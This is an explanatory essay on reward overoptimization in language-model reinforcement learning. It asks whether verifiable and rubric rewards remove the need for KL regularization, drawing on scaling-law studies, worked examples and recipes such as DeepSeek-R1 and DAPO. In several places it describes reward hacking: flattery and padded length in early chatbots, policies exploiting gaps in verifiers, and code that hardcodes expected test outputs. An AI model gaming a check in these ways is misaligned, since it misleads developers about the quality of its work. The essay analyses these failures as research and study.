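# Whether verifiable and rubric-based rewards dissolve the tradeoff between better reward models and stronger regularization

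## What is overoptimization, and what are the two main ways to limit it?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. They want to improve the true reward, which is how good a response really is, but nobody can measure that for every response a model writes during training. They therefore almost always train on a proxy reward, a score that a computer can easily produce and that agrees with the true reward most of the time.

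Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true one. It is also an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a statistic stops being informative once people use it as a target. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score doesn't quite match the true goal. In early chatbots, the symptoms included flattery of the user and long, confident answers that were no more helpful than short ones.

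### How training on preferences works

Most of what researchers know about overoptimization comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the original ChatGPT. Developers start with a model already tuned on examples of good answers. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people mark which one they prefer. Comparisons work well because people can often tell which of two explanations is clearer even when they can't say what makes an explanation clear. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step when it trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF.

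A second neural network, the learned reward model, then turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training drives down the loss

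−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of three points means 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing.

From here on the reward model takes the place of the people. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the responses with higher scores. The usual objective is not the score alone but

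maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is a fixed reference policy (normally the model before this training step), and E is the average over prompts and π's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over π's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when π often writes responses that π₀ would rarely write. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets how strongly it discourages moving away from π₀.

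This objective has an exact solution, and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

The case for accepting this drawback depends on where reward models go wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give two common explanations of overoptimization. One is that the comparisons cover only the sort of response the original model writes, so a changed policy soon produces text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, and some poor responses score high. A KL penalty addresses this directly. The other is that the reward model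 has learned a spurious cue from the comparisons. Length is the classic example, and a policy can exploit it without moving very far from the original model.

Much recent work updates the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, say eight. GRPO scores them, then computes a weight for each by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Responses with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely, in proportion to the weight. If two of the eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, and the two good responses each get a weight of about +1.7 and the six bad ones about −0.6. If all eight score the same, the group produces no update. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs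 an additional network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The standard version of GRPO includes a KL penalty, though Lambert notes that many teams training models to reason have switched it off.

### The experiment that measured the effect

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward throughout optimization, and collecting that many human judgments costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between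 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized the proxy score with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with best-of-n sampling. The KL penalty was zero in all but one set of PPO runs. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy, but draws n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

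In both cases the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, leveled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The β in these curves is a fitted constant, not the weight on the KL penalty, which is also written as β. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement before overoptimization sets in, and β is how strongly overoptimization bends the curve back down. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the prediction held. This is much stronger evidence for the curve than a fit to existing data would be.

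For example, one sample question in the paper is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and among 30,000 answers the top one was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also only another reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between such a model and what people actually want.

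Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the proxy failing outside the range of its training data. For instance, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, and a reward model that has learned this pattern will keep giving higher scores to very long answers, where the pattern no longer holds. They infer that the fall needs a cause other than independent noise because they prove that, if the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly, since some of the selection would be for noise.

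The same rise and fall occurs in other set-ups. Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language-model judges. In one run, the policy's Elo rating under a larger reference judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

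### Improving the reward or restraining the optimizer

A developer facing such a curve can either make the reward more accurate, so that the proxy and the true reward diverge later, or restrain the optimizer, so that training stops before they diverge. The second approach is usually called regularization, which here means any restraint on the optimizer that does not change the reward, such as a KL penalty or early stopping.

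Improving the reward worked in the gold-model experiment. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies reached higher gold scores; in the reinforcement-learning runs, α stayed about the same across sizes while the fitted β shrank. More comparisons also helped above about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models barely beat chance. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two gains as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

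Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by its agreement with a fixed set of comparisons, which can be misleading. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference labels at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Even so, a reward model needs to be accurate on the responses the policy comes to write, which a fixed test set does not measure.

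When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty just made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, so if anything it widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Lambert says a higher KL penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence, but cites no experiment. The measured result seems the better guide for now, at least for learned reward models of this type. It implies that a KL penalty can help stop the policy at a good point but cannot improve the gold score at a given divergence. A restraint that works through something other than divergence, such as a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, might behave differently.

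The two methods trade off because the quality of the reward determines the best stopping point. Differentiating the reinforcement-learning curve shows that it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α set to 1 for illustration, a proxy with a fitted β of 0.5 peaks at a divergence of about 7 nats. A better proxy, with a β of 0.4, peaks at about 20 nats and at a gold score roughly a third higher. A developer with a poor reward therefore has to restrain the optimizer tightly and accept a small gain. Restraining it just as tightly with a good reward would lose most of the better reward's advantage.

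*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates reward data to regularization in a simplified model, where responses have normally distributed true rewards and M pairwise comparisons provide the only information about them. The best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the maximum KL divergence allowed to the policy, so the smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Divergence beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization, and each extra nat of useful divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain the data allow by only about 40%.

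They tested the dependence on M over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve fitted closely, although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so we don't yet know whether the same rate holds in reinforcement learning.

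These results all concern rewards learned from preferences, but much current training uses two other kinds. A response earns a verifiable reward by passing a check against a known answer, a set of tests or a rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is abbreviated RLVR. A rubric reward is a weighted score over written criteria for a prompt, where a language model judges whether the response meets each criterion.

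## Why would checkable rewards remove the need to choose?

In training with verifiable rewards, a check replaces the learned reward model. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy puts its final answer in a box, and a short program awards 1 point for 77 and 0 for anything else. For a coding problem, the program runs the policy's code on a few inputs and compares the outputs with known correct ones. Lambert says most setups of this kind use no learned reward model because models are "robust to over-optimization in these domains". Lambert is slightly more cautious in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, saying that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization" than reward models, so the KL penalty has a smaller role.

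If this is right, a developer with a good check can keep training as long as the score rises, since a higher score means better responses. Regularization would only slow that improvement.

### The argument from distribution shift

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell out the reasoning behind this. Their subject is a style of training that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its R1-Zero model, in which reinforcement learning starts directly from a model that has only learned to predict text. In steps, the argument is:

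1. With a learned reward model, the KL penalty guards against distribution shift, in which the policy comes to write responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.
2. A rule-based verifier has no training data to stray from. It is as accurate on the ten-thousandth update as on the first.
3. The penalty therefore guards against a problem that no longer exists, and developers can set β to zero.

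Liu and colleagues add that removing the penalty saves the memory and computation the reference policy needs, and may also improve results. They set β to zero throughout, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. This is good evidence that training can work without the penalty. But without penalized runs for comparison, the result can't establish that the penalty had become useless, or that the verifier's accuracy was the reason.

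The second step also has a hidden premise, which is that passing the check is the same thing as achieving the goal. Without it, the contrast between rules and reward models is much weaker than it looks. A reward model that nobody retrains is a fixed function too, and it gives a particular response the same score however far the policy has moved. What changes is how often the policy writes responses that the reward model misjudges. If e(x, y) is the proxy reward minus the true reward, then the average error on a prompt x is

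Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y)

with the sum running over all responses y. Moving the policy can change this average for any fixed reward that is wrong about some responses and right about others. Suppose an answer-matching program wrongly accepts one odd answer format, and the initial policy uses that format in one response out of 10,000. The error is negligible at first. If the policy came to use the format half the time, half of its responses would earn a point they might not deserve, although nobody had touched the program.

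Whether a KL penalty helps depends on where the reward makes its mistakes. A learned reward model tends to fail on text unlike its training data, and a KL penalty makes such text rarer. A program that checks answers fails wherever its author left a gap, and the gap may be close to what the policy already writes. One of Lambert's examples tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stored the three expected outputs would also pass, and it would be short, ordinary-looking code. Policies do exploit gaps like this in practice. A KL penalty might not help much here. If so, the developer would need better tests, and Liu and colleagues could be right to drop the penalty even though the verifier isn't accurate everywhere.

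The premise is most plausible for mathematics problems with a single correct number. Even there, the program that checks the final answer ignores the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. According to Lambert, the group that coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But a coding problem can have many correct solutions, and its tests check a solution without comparing it to a single true answer. "Verifiable" is the better name for that reason, and because it is a weaker claim than "ground truth".

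### Other reasons for using rules and dropping the penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's rule-based reward as the sum of a score for correctness and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. (It did use one later to reward helpfulness in the full R1 model.) DeepSeek judged rules harder to exploit than neural reward models, but rules could still have errors of their own.

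DeepSeek also kept the KL penalty, but made it very weak. With β at 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats would subtract 0.1 points of reward in the objective from the previous section. Every 400 steps, the company replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty set no fixed limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point. Over the 10,400-step run, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a penalty can slow the policy down, but it can't do what the first step of the distribution-shift argument describes, because the reference policy moves along with the policy being trained.

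Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the penalty altogether in *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, but for a different reason from that of Liu and colleagues. They say RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior while keeping it near the initial model. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning can end up very far from where it began, so they see no need for the restriction. This argument concerns capability and would apply just as well to a policy training against a poor reward model. It leaves open whether the proxy and the true reward diverge during training. If the argument is correct, the penalty limits capability more than it did in RLHF, but that doesn't make it less necessary.

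DAPO addressed reward accuracy separately. It used a rule-based reward because policies hack reward models. Programs that parse mathematical expressions make mistakes, so the team used a language model to rewrite the problems until every answer was an integer. For instance, where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c. This produced 17,000 problems with answers that a program can easily compare. DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 to 50%, from 30% with ordinary GRPO, but the published breakdown attributes the gain to other changes and has no entry for the penalty.

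Two other teams did test the penalty directly. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without it. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference model was almost zero, and the policy's AIME 2024 score nearly stopped improving. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar test by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which found that the penalty limited growth in response length and didn't seem essential in large-scale training. Both results fit the argument from capability, but they provide little evidence for or against the argument from distribution shift, because a penalty can obstruct learning whether or not the verifier is accurate.

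### Which recipes drop the penalty, and which keep it

Most of the well-known open recipes of 2025 and 2026 train their reasoning models without a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, but their developers give a variety of reasons:

- The team behind the Chinese model GLM-4.5 left it out without explanation in *GLM-4.5* (2025), though it did stress how precise the rewards for reasoning tasks are.
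- For the successor model, it removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to *GLM-5* (2026).
- The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open American model, call removal common practice. They say it allows less restricted updates and did not lead to overoptimization or instability.
- For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, the reason was hardware. The policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

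In this group, only Liu and colleagues base the change on the accuracy of a rule-based verifier. Some of the other recipes go beyond what that argument can support. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning are general chat, where a language model scores the responses, sometimes with no reference answer. GLM-5's developers also used judge models for some of the pass-or-fail rewards in its reasoning training. A judge model is a learned network and may well be unreliable on unfamiliar text, so the second step of the argument doesn't cover it. The Olmo 3 team's remark about overoptimization would be important evidence if it held for the chat prompts in particular, but it is a single sentence with no figures.

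Dropping the penalty isn't necessary for good results either. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the Light-R1 and Logic-RL projects kept it and also reported large improvements.

Developers who keep a KL penalty, or bring one back, usually do so for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when small models were trained with GRPO on tasks where the only reward comes at the end, training collapsed and the error rate rose without a KL penalty. That penalty measured divergence from the policy that had written the current batch of responses, so it did not tie the policy to its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, says that the penalty is "creeping back" for long tasks with many steps, and cites the coding model Cursor Composer 2.

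The difference between these two restraints also explains some conflicting accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Lambert lists Kimi K2 through K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. But for stability, K2's objective includes a term that discourages each update from moving far from the policy that produced the current responses. This term slows the policy's change without tying it to a fixed reference policy.

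Such limits matter more in training for tool use, where a separate copy of the policy usually writes the responses and may be slightly out of date or compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that instability increased once a task ran past 10 turns and was absent below 5. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. To limit the effect of the mismatch between copies, GLM-5's training ignores any token (a word or piece of a word) whose probabilities under the two differ by more than a factor of two. It also keeps GRPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or lower it by more than 20%, in one round of updates.

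All of these are forms of regularization and may also affect overoptimization. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's limit on the size of each update made the policy move away from the initial model much more slowly. The limit also seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. A recipe with β = 0 is therefore a poor example of training without regularization.

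### Three versions of the claim

"Verifiable rewards remove the tradeoff" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The narrowest version of the claim is that checkable rewards let developers drop the KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy. This has strong practical support in mathematics and code, where many teams have dropped the penalty and trained good models. But the claim covers only one form of regularization, and it could be true because the penalty obstructs learning, because the penalty fails to catch the verifier's errors, or because the verifier makes very few errors.

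A stronger version of the claim is that reward accuracy no longer limits the results. Lambert's remarks about robustness come close to this view, but developers still act as if accuracy matters. The DAPO team rewrote its problems to avoid parsing errors. In an experiment on a smaller model, the GLM-4.5 team found that science training worked significantly better with a small set of expert-verified questions than with data of mixed quality. Expert-verified questions may be better in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward accuracy, but its result is hard to reconcile with the claim that accuracy no longer matters.

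The broadest version of the claim is that developers no longer have to choose between improving the reward and restraining the optimizer. This would be true if the check and the goal were identical, because there would be nothing to overoptimize. Successful training without a KL penalty is not enough to establish it. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for learned rewards, with α still set to 1, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.1 moves the peak from about 20 nats to more than 60 million, far beyond any real training run. Nobody knows whether the same curve describes verifiers. If it did, a developer with a very accurate check would be right to remove the penalty, but the tradeoff would still exist, with its best setting at or near zero restraint. A less accurate check, or a policy better at finding its gaps, would require more restraint.

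## What does a KL penalty do when the reward is only pass or fail?

Suppose a verifier makes some errors and training finds the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective. Real training may stop short of that policy or end up somewhere else, but the exact solution shows that a pass/fail reward and a graded score with the same blind spot can lead to very different policies.

### The ideal optimum

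For a single prompt, that objective is the average, over the policy's own responses y, of

r(y) + β log π₀(y) − β log π(y)

The first two terms combine into β log( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ). The products inside that logarithm don't sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

In terms of π\*, the objective is

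β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the one best policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves the policy toward π\*, which is the reference policy with probability shifted toward higher-scoring responses.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means when the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), and leaves rejected responses alone until the final division by Z. If a is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that pass, the fraction that pass at the optimum is

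a · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − a + a · exp(1/β) )

As β falls toward zero, this fraction approaches 1 and π\* approaches the filtered model. The filtered model is the reference policy restricted to responses the verifier accepts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −log a, the smallest of any policy that always passes. That is about 1.4 nats if a quarter of the reference policy's responses pass and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand does.

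The same β therefore restrains the policy by different amounts on different prompts. In Dymetman's example, reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time.

With no KL penalty, the objective is the pass rate, so every distribution over passing responses scores 1. The filtered model gets the same score as a policy that always repeats one correct solution, or one that gives only incorrect responses that pass. A tiny penalty would break the tie in favor of the filtered model. Without one, the outcome depends on the details of training.

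### A worked example

Take a prompt to which the reference policy gives a correct response 20% of the time and an accepted error (a wrong response that passes) 5% of the time. The verifier rejects the other 75%. Now compare two rewards. One is pass/fail. The other comes from a learned reward model that scores correct responses 1, those same errors 1.5 and everything else 0. The formula for π\* gives the following results:

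| β | Pass/fail: correct | Pass/fail: accepted errors | Learned score: correct | Learned score: errors | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 36% | 15% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 46% | 31% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 19% | 34% | 63% | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 3% | 97% | 1.49 |

As the penalty weakens, correctness under the learned score peaks at about 46%, near β = 0.44, and then collapses while the average score keeps rising, which is overoptimization. With the pass/fail reward, correctness only rises. The hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are errors, stays at 20% because the formula multiplies the probabilities of correct responses and accepted errors by the same factor.

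As β falls, responses that score above the policy's average become more common and those that score below it become less common. Under a pass/fail reward, a correct response scores 1 and the average can never exceed 1, so lowering β never makes a correct response less common. Under the learned score, errors eventually pull the average above 1, and lowering β further then makes correct responses less common.

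So the protection comes from the reward having only two values. Greater accuracy doesn't explain it, since both rewards misjudge the same 5% of responses. It also doesn't require a program to do the checking. A developer could get the same protection by treating any learned score above 0.5 as a pass and the rest as fails, and correctness would then rise toward 80%.

But the penalty can't reduce the other 20%, because β only affects how many rejected responses remain, with a larger β bringing back more. Getting past 80% requires a better verifier. If new tests caught half of the accepted errors, the limit would rise to about 89%. In this ideal case, a developer who cares only about correctness has no tradeoff to make. The best plan is to keep β as close to zero as possible and put all the effort into the verifier.

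However, the hacked share stays constant only within a single prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 90% correct responses and no accepted errors, and half are hard, with 0.1% correct responses and 0.9% accepted errors. Errors make up about 1% of accepted responses under the reference policy but 45% under the filtered model, which passes on every hard prompt and does so with an error 90% of the time. Overall correctness still rises from 45% to 55%. A KL penalty would reduce errors, but only by making the policy fail more often on the hard prompts.

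The result also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If the answer key for a math problem is wrong, every accepted response to that problem is an error, and lowering β lowers correctness. On any one prompt, lowering β under a pass/fail reward can move correctness in only one direction. But average correctness over a mix of problems with right and wrong answer keys could rise at first and fall later.

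With graded scores, accuracy can again fall as the KL penalty weakens if a wrong response outscores a correct one. Partial credit makes this possible even without a learned reward model. A correct but brief response might meet eight of ten written criteria, while a wrong but thorough one meets nine. If the penalty coefficient β is small enough, that 0.1 difference in score is enough to make the policy favor the wrong response.

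### When the error in the reward has no limit

The learned score in the example overrates errors by a modest amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that can be wrong by any amount. Its main theorem applies when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policy then achieves an average score as high as you like at a KL divergence as small as you like.

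The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a very high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Responses above the threshold then add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased, and with heavy tails it shrinks to zero as t grows.

For instance, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such scores once in 10,000 responses gains at least 100 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 100 points would require a divergence of 5,000 nats. If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, such a small change to the policy hardly affects it, so nearly all of the gain is error,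 and the KL penalty fails to prevent it because the policy has barely moved.

A bounded reward rules this out. If scores run from 0 to 1, making a hack more common by one response in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the average. To gain half a point, the policy would have to hack about half the time. If the hack originally had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, that would mean a divergence of about 20 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 2 points, which is more than the half-point gain. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe, but they warn that a bound can introduce errors of its own. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

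A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. The learned score in the worked example never exceeds 1.5, and correctness still drops to 3%.

It isn't clear that learned reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible sequence, so heavier tails could still exist.

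Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the true reward keeps growing as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues did see the true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors in real reward models are not independent of quality. If so, pass/fail rewards do benefit from avoiding heavy-tailed errors, but in practice they probably benefit more from having only two values.

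### Variety among correct answers

Even if a check is perfect, a policy can lose variety in its responses, which the reward doesn't measure. Researchers often track this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for large k shows how many problems a model can solve given enough attempts, and it falls when the model writes nearly the same response every time.

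*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

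Lucky guesses probably don't explain this, although a model with more varied answers would hit the right number by chance more often. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. That check covered few problems, but the same pattern appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

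Without a penalty, the objective doesn't reward variety, so nothing stops the policy from losing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes the policy toward fewer outcomes. On this account, a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability under the policy, so that rare successes count for more.

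Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested the penalty with a nearly perfect check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program verifies every step, and kept 200 problems for testing. They also tested their own method, α-DPG, which trains directly toward the filtered model. Its setting α ranges from 0, which favors keeping every solution the filtered model would write, to 1, which favors avoiding failures.

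| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |

Training without a penalty raised accuracy by almost 15 points, but the model could solve 11 fewer of the 200 test problems within 256 attempts than before. On one problem examined closely, the unpenalized model wrote the same proof all 16 times. A strong penalty preserved coverage but eliminated most of the accuracy gain. The α = 0.96 result suggests that a developer doesn't have to give up so much, although it comes from one model and one task.

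The formula for the ideal optimum implies that β = 0.1 should barely reduce accuracy, so the size of that loss is surprising. Even on a problem where only 1% of the reference policy's responses pass, the optimal policy would pass 99.6% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to the short training run (200 steps) and to the test problems being new to the model.

Dymetman offers another explanation, which is that the model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Language models write one token at a time. Concentrating on a single passing response is easy for them, since at each position they only have to learn which token comes next. Spreading probability over all the passing responses in the right proportions requires coordinating many choices, and for some checks no model of this kind can do it. The objective then has to rank the policies that remain. The difference in value between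 two of them is

(difference in pass rate) − β · (difference in KL divergence from the reference policy)

If β is small, even a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training tends to favor policies that concentrate on a few responses likely to pass.

A toy model with 27 possible responses shows the effect. Each response is a string of three symbols, and it passes if the first and last symbols match. In the policy, the third symbol can depend on the second but not on the first, so the policy can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.5, the best policy that Dymetman found still used about 19 different strings. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three strings that repeat one symbol, whereas the filtered model would give about half to the other six passing strings. At β = 0.1, the policy gave 97% to a single string.

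Keeping the variety, though, would have meant hardly improving the pass rate. By one standard measure, the policy of this type closest to the filtered model passes only 39% of the time, compared with the original 35%. When a model can't represent the filtered model, choosing β again means trading variety against pass rate, both of which the developer wants. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and nobody has shown how far large language models fall short in this way. A collapse of this kind would also undo the guarantee about the hacked share. If the one surviving response on some prompt were an accepted error, the hacked share there would be close to 100%.

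The ordinary KL penalty did less well in other experiments. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. On the benchmark closest to the training data, pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7% without a penalty and to 71.8% with one. But on mathematics, the same models' average over several multi-attempt scores fell from 60.4% to 52.4% without the penalty and to 48.5% with it. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

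Li and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), can stay small when the policy drops responses that the reference policy often wrote. The reversed penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), penalizes those omissions, and with it the mathematics average stayed at 61.0%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because they applied the reversed penalty only to questions that the starting model already answered reliably and left the policy unrestrained on the rest.

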